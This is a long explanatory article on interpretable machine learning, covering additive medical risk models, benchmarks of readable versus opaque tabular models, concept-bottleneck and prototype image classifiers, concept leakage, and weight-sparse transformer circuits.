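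Caruana (2017) used an imaginary model trained on a million patients to make this point in a talk. Although the model's AUC is 0.95, he concluded that an expert must be able to understand and edit it before anyone uses it on patients. The AUC measures how well a model predicts deaths under existing care, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know what would happen under different care. A randomised trial could measure that, but Caruana and colleagues note that withholding care to collect better data is usually unethical.

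Accuracy comparisons can therefore understate the value of a readable model. Correcting a serious error can even lower the model's measured accuracy. The ability to make such corrections is also a practical reason for a hospital to want a readable model, since the hospital needs better admission decisions and has little use for a high AUC on old records.

A hospital could use the readable model only to look for strange patterns, repair the data, and then train the most accurate opaque model available. An additive model used this way would find many such patterns, but it could miss one that depends on three or four inputs and that only the network can represent. Something close to this approach was possible in the 1990s, when the researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural networks, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They declined because they could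 not find out what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned to predict that pregnancy lowered risk. The chest-pain and lung-disease curves later showed that this worry was reasonable.

The benefit also depends on doctors reading the curves correctly, and only experiments with users can show whether they do. Asthma was an easy case, because any doctor knows that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model's jump in risk at age 67 is harder to interpret. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain it, but they also list overfitting and correlation with other inputs as possible causes of such details.

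### How often opaque models win

Two medical datasets are too few to show how much accuracy readable models usually lose. Researchers have compared readable and opaque models on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes from a public collection, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. The readable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven elements each, such as rules or weights. The opaque models were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, support vector machines (which draw curved boundaries between classes), and trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements.

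The best opaque model had a higher F1 score than the best readable one on 62 of the 90 datasets (69 percent). The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The gap was small on most datasets, but the opaque model was far ahead on a few and the readable model was far ahead on a few others. Opaque models gained most where no straight line could separate the two outcomes. They gained less on noisy data, which agrees with Rudin's account of noise. A small model trained to imitate the best opaque one did slightly better, on average, than a small model trained on the original data.

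The researchers picked the winner in each group by its test score, which favours the group with more entries, in this case the opaque models. Their limit of seven elements is also much stricter than most advocates of readable models demand, and it excludes additive models like the one for pneumonia.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested that missing group. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. They searched broadly over settings, for a total of 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each pairing of model and dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data, which still leaves open the possibility that readable models lose more often than they win, or lose by a little on average.

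A performance gap can also disappear when interpretable models are compared only with weak neural networks. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, discusses a review of 430 datasets which found that additive models had caught up with neural networks. The typical network in that review had only 21 parameters, far fewer than a company with millions of policies would use.

The January 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues covers 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, such as a price, and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. It shows how much the choice of readable model matters, but it does not measure the gap between readable and opaque models. On numerical outcomes the order was clear, with EBMs first, symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula that fits the data) close behind, and linear models near the bottom. On yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive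 Bayes, a simple method, did badly, but the other methods overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable order.

They attribute the difference to the task. A numerical prediction has to follow the shape of the data closely, so an inflexible method will do worse. With yes-or-no outcomes, the two groups overlap, and performance depends on where each model happens to place the boundary. Simple properties of a dataset, such as how close to linear it was, predicted 64 percent of the variation in difficulty for numerical outcomes but only 28 percent for yes-or-no outcomes.

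This affects any estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. A company that compares a neural network with linear regression for predicting house prices will find a large gap, but an EBM may close much of it. The rearrest and loan results in the previous section were for yes-or-no outcomes, where readable methods differ less, so they may be a poor guide to numerical predictions.

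Billa and colleagues also removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. EBMs and symbolic regression still ranked near the top. Symbolic regression did relatively worse as datasets grew, apparently because it kept producing very short formulas when the data could support longer ones.

### The gap on current leaderboards

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) measured the gap most directly in *TabArena*, an ongoing public contest. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They tried up to 200 random settings for most models, and the range of settings for EBMs came from the method's own developers, so these interpretable models had a fair chance.

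TabArena rates models with Elo, the system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss, and a random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. Elo ignores the size of each win, so Erickson and colleagues also calculate how much lower the best model's error was on each dataset, as a percentage of the given model's error, and average the results across datasets. The last column below comes from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the official ratings in June 2026. All the ratings are for tuned models, each averaging the predictions of several versions, except TabPFN-3, which ran with default settings.

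| Model | Type | Elo, 2025 | Average shortfall in error, 2025 | Elo, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | – | – | 1673 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% | 1513 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% | 1433 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% | 1417 |
| EBM | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% | 1272 |
| Random forest | Many trees | 1201 | 14.9% | 1171 |

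In 2025, LightGBM led the EBM by 240 points, which meant the EBM would win on only about one dataset in five. Its losses were usually modest. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, and therefore an error of 0.100, a shortfall of 14.4 percent puts the best model's error at about 0.086 and its AUC at 0.914. LightGBM, with a shortfall of 8.3 percent, would have an AUC of about 0.907. Some banks and insurers would pay a lot for that difference, though a small clinic might never notice it.

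The EBM did better than the random forest, which Breiman used in 2001 as an example of an accurate but opaque model. But opaque models have also improved since then.

Much of that improvement comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. A bank can give such a network its past loans and a new application, and get a prediction in a single pass, with no further training. This process produces no curve or rule list for the bank's loans that anyone could inspect. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes itself as the first study of the inner workings of these models. It found some orderly structure inside one of them, TabPFN, but reports that researchers still understand very little about how such models reach their predictions.

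These models have widened the gap. In June 2026, the best model of any other type led the EBM by 241 Elo points, or about four wins for each loss. TabPFN-3 led it by 401 points, or about ten wins for each loss. Ratings from the same date are safer to compare, because Elo depends on which models are included. LightGBM's rating fell by 99 points between the two dates, though nothing suggests it became less accurate.

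Other tests suggest how large the advantage is, though mostly against boosted trees and not EBMs. *TabTune* (2025) puts it at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets and XGBoost 0.828. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. The tie between readable and opaque models in the 2018 FICO challenge may therefore not hold against the models a bank could use today, although a consistent advantage can still be small.

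Results on large datasets conflict. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that open-source foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows but did worse than tuned traditional methods on larger tables and on grouped data, such as several records from the same patient. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on medical data. TabPFN-3 did better on small diabetes and heart disease datasets, but XGBoost did better on two large collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.819 to TabPFN-3's 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. By October 2026, however, AIMultiple, an industry analyst, was reporting that boosted trees no longer caught up with foundation models on large tables. On large tables with both numerical and categorical data, two newer foundation models, LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5, averaged an AUC of 89.2 percent, compared with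 87.6 percent for LightGBM.

Anyone choosing a model for a table with a few thousand rows can now expect the best opaque model to outperform an EBM nearly every time, usually by a few points or less. For a hospital with hundreds of thousands of records, the best opaque model may still be a set of boosted trees, and the expected gap is smaller. Neither comparison accounts for the kind of error the asthma curve revealed, because leaderboards score each model on data collected the same way as its training data.

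### Too many curves to read

Leaderboards list an EBM as readable no matter how many curves it has. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues had 4,456 terms, so a doctor who spent one minute on each would need more than 74 hours to read them all. Like a scorecard with 3,000 lines, the model is decomposable but not simulatable. Even the pneumonia model's 56 terms are too many to hold in mind at once.

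Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model of that size. They suggest sorting the terms separately for each patient, since usually fewer than 100 matter much for any one. For one patient with a 93 percent predicted risk of readmission, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. A doctor can quickly read these counts and see that their contribution makes sense.

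Sorting helps explain a single prediction but is less useful for finding errors like the one about asthma. An error that makes a patient look safer than they are lowers the risk score, so it won't appear in a list of the reasons for a high score. To find it, the doctor would have to look at the terms that lowered the risk for patients the model had marked as safe, whom nobody had much reason to check. Errors that affect a small group, such as the imagined one about pregnancy, would also rank low in any list of terms sorted by importance across all patients.

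Reading each curve separately can be misleading even when there are few curves. The four counts of hospital stays overlap, because a stay last month adds to all of them. No single curve therefore gives the effect of one more stay, and a model trained on slightly different inputs might divide the points among the four differently. Pair terms cause a similar problem. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer, the age-cancer term is highest for the youngest. Someone who read only the age curve would misjudge a young cancer patient's risk.

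A builder could respond by keeping fewer curves. Caruana and colleagues observe that a few terms usually account for most of the importance while many contribute little, so dropping hundreds of them might barely reduce accuracy. TabArena does not measure that loss, because it sets no limit on the number of curves. The comparison on 90 datasets set a limit of seven elements, and small models still matched or beat the best opaque one on 28 of the datasets.

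## Image classifiers that reason through named concepts and examples

Unlike the columns in a bank's table, the individual pixels of a photograph mean little. An additive model fitted to colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, would have 150,528 curves. An analyst could read each curve, but none would be useful, because nobody can identify a bird's species from the amount of green in one spot. If the bird moved slightly to the left, almost every pixel value would change.

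Builders of interpretable image classifiers usually keep a neural network to find meaningful parts, such as a beak or a bone spur, and make only the last stage interpretable. In one design, the last stage uses named concepts. In another, it compares pieces of the image with pieces of stored training images.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a network to predict through named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such networks by resizing one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one unit per concept. During training, they penalised each unit when it disagreed with a human label for its concept. If g is the part of the network that scores the concepts in an image x, and f is the part that turns those scores into an answer, the prediction is

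ŷ = f(g(x))

so the image can affect the answer only through the concept scores. Training requires human labels for the concepts, but the finished model needs only the image.

The researchers tried two tasks. One was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

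Suppose a photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo with a yellow leaf just behind its beak, and the network mistakes the leaf for part of the bill. The model calculates each species' total by multiplying each concept score by the species' points for that concept and adding the results.

| Concept | Score | Points, yellow-billed cuckoo | Points, black-billed cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bill | 0.8 | +3 | −2 |
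| Black bill | 0.2 | −2 | +3 |
| White spots on tail | 0.4 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.4 | −1.0 |

The model answers "yellow-billed cuckoo". A user who looks at the scores can see the mistake and correct the bill colour, which sets the first score to 0 and the second to 1. The totals become −1.6 and 3.0, and the answer changes to "black-billed cuckoo". She needs to recognise a black bill, but she doesn't need to know anything about cuckoos. An ordinary network has no single number for bill colour that she could change.

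Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded concept labels. On the X-rays, correcting just two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and Koh and colleagues say that careful human studies would have to confirm the benefit. (A later section describes a trial of an interpretable model with doctors who read brain recordings.)

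The last stage was also harder to interpret for X-rays than for birds. The bird models used a weighted sum, as in the example, but the X-ray models used a small three-layer neural network, so a doctor could check the ten concept scores but could not easily work out the grade from them. Replacing that network with a weighted sum made corrections less helpful, and the researchers could not explain why.

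Accuracy depended on how they trained the two parts. In joint training, the program minimises

(error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts)

so it can bend the concepts a little if that improves the answer. In independent training, f learns from the human concept labels and has no influence on g. Lower errors are better in this table:

| Model | X-ray error, in grades | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
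| Concept bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Opaque network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Opaque network also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. This is less surprising given that radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and 6.5 with independent training. The opaque network in the last row is arguably a fairer comparison because it learned from the same human labels. The bottleneck models scored at least 3.7 points lower than that network on birds.

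Joint training also made corrections less useful. With λ set very low on the X-ray task, entering the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that the units no longer quite represented the concepts they were named after.

The bottleneck did much better than the opaque network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The opaque network misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2 percent. A concept such as "red wing" occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor clue to it. As with the asthma patients, an ordinary test set would not have shown this difference.

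### Comparing parts with stored examples

Someone has to think of the concepts and label them, which is expensive. A prototype network needs only the species name for each training photograph. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network.

ProtoPNet first uses a standard image network to turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a few hundred numbers. It stores ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype has the same format as a patch. The model compares every prototype with all 49 patches and keeps the closest match. If d is the distance between the two descriptions and ε is a tiny constant, then

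similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The model then multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

During training, the program moves the patches of each photograph towards prototypes of the right species and away from the others. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that a user can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights.

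In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a stored woodpecker head with a similarity of 6.499, and the wing matched a stored wing with a similarity of 4.392. The classifier adds these similarities into the sum that produces its answer, whereas a post hoc explanation only estimates what mattered.

The researchers built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was more accurate in two cases, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate in four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Both gains came with the two weakest networks, so they may be due more to those networks than to prototypes.

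Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, close to that of some of the best image networks of the time. But the combined model has three times as many prototypes to inspect, and combining networks usually raises the accuracy of opaque models too. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8 percent, while the one fully opaque model in the comparison reached 84.1 percent.

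A matching pair of patches shows the user that the network treats two wings as similar, but not whether the reason is their colour, stripes or outline, because an opaque network computes the similarity. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain the prototypes, which brings back some of the post hoc explanation that the design was meant to avoid.

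### Extracting concepts from a trained network

People who choose concepts in advance may leave out important ones or include ones that a photograph can't show. Language models make the same mistake, such as suggesting "warm to the touch" for skin lesions. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a project at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, instead starts from what an opaque network has already learned.

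The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the opaque network's internal activity using many units, only a few of which are active for any one image. Ideally, each unit stands for one concept. For each unit, they give GPT-4.1 ten images that activate the unit strongly and ten that don't, and GPT-4.1 proposes a name for the concept. It then marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. The researchers use these labels to train a concept layer on top of the original network, followed by a weighted sum that relies on few concepts.

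Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The method removes most of the human labour that made the 2020 design expensive, though someone still has to check that the concepts make sense.

The table gives accuracy when, on average, about five concepts account for at least 95 percent of the evidence for or against an answer. "Best earlier" is the most accurate older concept method in the same comparison.

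| Task | Best earlier | New method | Opaque network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 69.1% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | 64.6% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | 62.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% |

The concept models therefore scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower than the opaque networks. Those networks were ResNets, an older design, and the concept models reused them, so the gap measures the effect of adding a concept layer, not how far the concept models are behind the best image classifier of 2026. De Santis told MIT News, in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, that opaque models still perform better. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026), which also extracts concepts from a trained network, reports narrowing the gap on 11 image tasks, but not closing it.

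In return, the user gets an answer short enough to check. The new model misclassified one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, largely because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which the image didn't contain. Setting that score to zero corrected the answer.

### A simpler model of breast cancer risk

Mirai is an opaque model that uses a mammogram to estimate how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer within five years. Researchers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients and have since tested it at seven hospitals on three continents. An image network processes four X-ray views, two of each breast, and a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) combines the results into a risk estimate.

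In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even for patients with lesions that needed attention, so it evidently relied on differences between the two breasts.

Their simplified model, AsymMirai, keeps Mirai's image network but replaces the transformer with a few simple steps. For each pair of views, it subtracts the network's features for the left breast from those for the right at each location and finds the small window with the largest difference. It then averages the results from the two pairs. The radiologist gets a risk score and a box on the mammogram marking the area that produced the score.

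| Cancer within | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The loss of 0.04 to 0.05 is statistically significant, and it is larger than it looks because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At five years, Mirai's AUC is 0.21 above guessing and AsymMirai's is 0.16 above, so the simpler model loses about a quarter of the useful signal. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so they share roughly half their variation. Donnelly and colleagues call left-right difference "a key to Mirai's reasoning", which seems fair, but the transformer must also use something else that helps.

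The box can show a radiologist when to discount a risk score. AsymMirai predicted high risk for one patient who did not develop cancer, and the box showed that poor positioning of the breast had distorted the prediction. Mirai also put this patient at the 84th percentile of risk but gave no indication why, so a radiologist would have no reason to doubt its score.

AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 among 183 patients for whom the box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. If this result held up elsewhere, a clinic could tell in advance which scores to trust. But the group was small, cancer was rare in it, and the researchers set the cut-off for "nearly the same place" using the same data.

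AsymMirai shows where the two breasts differ but not what the difference is, because the image network it shares with Mirai remains opaque. Both models were less accurate for African American patients than for white patients, which Donnelly and colleagues attribute to the small number of African American patients in Mirai's original training data.

### When a score carries more than its name

A serious objection to concept bottlenecks is that a concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. A model with leakage may match an opaque network because it is partly opaque itself.

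Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always "no". A model that used only those answers could do no better than guess, but theirs was right 69 percent of the time.

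It could do this because the scores were graded rather than yes-or-no. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the 9 might get 0.04 for "is a 4" and the 0 might get 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the difference between them contains information about the digit's shape, and the last stage learned to use it. The researchers had trained the concept scores before the odd-or-even task, so joint training was not the cause.

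A second experiment left out a relevant concept. The right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had units for only two of them. When those two differ, the answer depends on the third. The true values of those two concepts alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third.

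*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy above the maximum that the true concepts would allow. For the digits, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. In real tasks, nobody knows that maximum, so researchers need other tests.

One such test replaces the concept names with random words. De Santis and colleagues did this to an earlier bird classifier whose designers had linked each concept to particular species and labelled it only in photographs of those species. With random words, the classifier still came close to the opaque network's accuracy while using only one or two "concepts" per answer. A label that appears only on photographs of one species effectively identifies that species, whatever word is used.

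Their own method only partly passed this test. With three to five concepts per answer, real concepts beat random words, but with ten or more, the two did about equally well. Even with five, random words did far better than chance, so some of the 73.7 percent on birds may come from leakage.

Leakage matters most when someone acts on the scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the aggressiveness score also carries information about spread, a doctor who corrects that score may unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

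### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the last stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding lowered accuracy to about 50 percent on tasks where the concepts contained no useful information, as it should. Rounding is only a partial remedy, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no questions can together capture a good deal about an image.

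Strictness can also greatly reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers trained with only 22 concepts. One whose design limits leakage was 47.6 percent accurate, while another with 500 extra unnamed units was 73.3 percent accurate.

How much accuracy a strict bottleneck loses therefore depends mostly on whether its list of concepts is complete. Ten concepts were enough for knee X-rays because doctors had defined the grade in those terms. Twenty-two are far too few to distinguish 200 species, and the problem is presumably worse for Steerling-8B, a language model that predicts through named concepts.

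Limiting the number of concepts per answer reduces accuracy less. In De Santis and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with a limit of five concepts was 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points below the average across six limits from 5 to 30. But the results with random words showed that a limit only reduces leakage and doesn't eliminate it.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes keeping the leakage and making it harmless. The unnamed units stay, but training also penalises the model for wrong answers after someone has corrected all its concepts, so it has to learn to use the corrections. The 73.3 percent model, trained this way, predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the strict one. For a typical species, about four of the five units it weighted most heavily were also among the strict model's top five. On this view, there is little reason to choose a strict model, because it offers the same partial explanation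 with much worse predictions.

That is persuasive for a birdwatcher who wants the right species, but less so for someone who has to justify a decision. The strict model's concept scores fully account for its answer, even when the answer is wrong, whereas 500 unnamed units may have determined the other model's answer.

Corrections are also less reliable than this training suggests, because a busy user will correct only a few concepts, and partial corrections can make predictions worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), tested bird classifiers with 50 concepts by correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the training Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed, 91.2 percent of these sequences included a point at which predictions were worse, on average, than with no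 corrections. An extra penalty for steps that make predictions worse lowered this to 51.4 percent and cut the average size of the worst setback by about 93 percent. The penalty barely changed accuracy, which stayed at about 78 percent.

Low leakage does not guarantee a readable model either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four concept-based designs, one of which has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores may be free of leakage, but a user who reads them learns little about how the model reached its answer.

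## A language model with almost all its weights set to zero

The image classifiers in the previous section used an opaque network for the hard part of the task and made only the last stage readable. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make whole language models easier to read by forcing almost all of their weights to zero, hoping that people could follow the few that remained. For some simple behaviours, people could trace what the models did down to individual neurons, but the models needed at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones of equal capability.

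### Why ordinary transformers are hard to read

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers called channels. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Some layers contain neurons, which read from some channels and write to others, while attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part affects another, and a weight of zero means the two are not connected.

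In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost none of the weights are zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that each neuron is connected to thousands of others and that most neurons seem to perform many functions. The same neuron might respond to closing brackets, French place names and words about money. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many shared neurons. If so, working out what an active neuron means requires checking many others.

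Having fewer connections should discourage this sharing. If a concept is spread over 200 neurons, a later neuron needs about 200 connections to use it. A neuron with only a few dozen connections can't do that, so training should favour storing the concept in one or two neurons.

Dense models may be less tangled than this account suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of units as the set produced by sparse autoencoders, researchers' usual tool for separating mixed concepts.

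### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a model similar in design to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Python code written by larger models. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. After each step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough to be kept.

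Each model started out dense, and the training program gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero by the end. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the neurons and attention channels to be active at once. They kept one dense component, a table of which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

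### Counting the connections behind a behaviour

The larger sparse models still have millions of nonzero weights, too many for anyone to read from end to end. Gao and colleagues instead measured the size of the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could carry out a given behaviour. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. One task requires tracking whether a variable is a set or a string, because adding to a set takes different code from adding to a string.

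For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the job alone. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. The program froze every other node at its average value, so that it carried no information about the text at hand, and minimised

(error on the task) + k × (number of nodes kept)

This is much like the formula for short rule lists, with a penalty for each node instead of each rule. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means it typically gives the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent. The researchers then counted the circuit's edges, which are the nonzero weights between its nodes, and averaged the counts across the 20 tasks to measure interpretability, with fewer edges counting as more interpretable.

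### Closing a string

In Python, text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and text that opens with a double mark must close with a double one. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, two neurons read the opening mark. One produces a signal that is positive for either kind of mark, and the other produces a signal that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
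2. In a later layer, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark, ignoring the words in between, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. If the copied signal is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

The models could still do their tasks when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuits for those tasks, but performance collapsed when they removed the circuits and left the rest. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation circuit have 41 edges, 32 of which are not part of the circuit. Some of the nodes have the same meaning across all the training data, but others respond to more than one thing.

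### Predicting errors from the bracket circuit

Another task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. A detector responds to each opening bracket, and an attention head (one of the units in an attention layer) averages the detector's value over the text so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list, and if so, the model predicts two brackets.

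An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list of the same length with one averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no new brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

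Gao and colleagues tested this on the full model, and it did fail on long nested lists. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model wrongly predicted two closing brackets. Dense models of similar capability also made the long-list error. So a readable model can reveal faults in opaque ones, at least when both have learned similar methods.

The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each by hand took about a day. The explanation of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 neurons and attention channels that seemed redundant. These have 1,217 edges, compared with 283 for the six channels in the explanation.

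### The price in compute

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, meaning that they predicted the next token equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion at that rate, and each answer would cost more by a similar factor.

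Much of the waste comes from hardware. The fastest circuits on an AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip either mostly multiplies by zero or uses its slower circuits. During training, the program must also calculate an adjustment for every weight, including the zeros, before selecting which ones to keep.

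Better software could recover some of this loss. Many neurons also go dead during training and do nothing useful, though the researchers expect this to improve. But they argue that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space to route each weight separately.

### How size moves the frontier

Gao and colleagues trained models with different sizes and numbers of nonzero weights, then plotted pretraining loss against circuit size to show the frontier between capability and interpretability. For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. But a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both measures.

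For example, a layer might connect 1,000 channels to 1,000 neurons through 10,000 nonzero weights, an average of 10 per neuron. Doubling the number of channels and neurons while keeping 10,000 nonzero weights reduces that average to 5, which makes each neuron easier to understand. The larger layer can still do anything the smaller one does by leaving the new neurons unused. It also has 4 million possible places for its weights instead of 1 million, so training may find a better arrangement.

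The improvement requires more computation, because current hardware still has to process most of the zeros. The doubled layer has four times as many weights to process, even though no more of them are nonzero. Training on more text, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The researchers also could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. The researchers hope to build interpretable models up to about as capable as GPT-3, but they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models of the day this way. They also say that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more efficient training would not be enough to make them interpretable.

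### Whether a small circuit means an understood model

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and one of their experiments shows its limits. They tried to replace each node's range of values with two, because an on-or-off signal is easier to explain than one whose strength also matters. Sparser models of the same total size had smaller circuits, but their nodes were generally harder to reduce to two values. The graded concept scores in the previous section had a similar problem.

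A more serious doubt is whether the circuits are faithful. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and a few did on the third. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to contain such a circuit, but the search still found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she".

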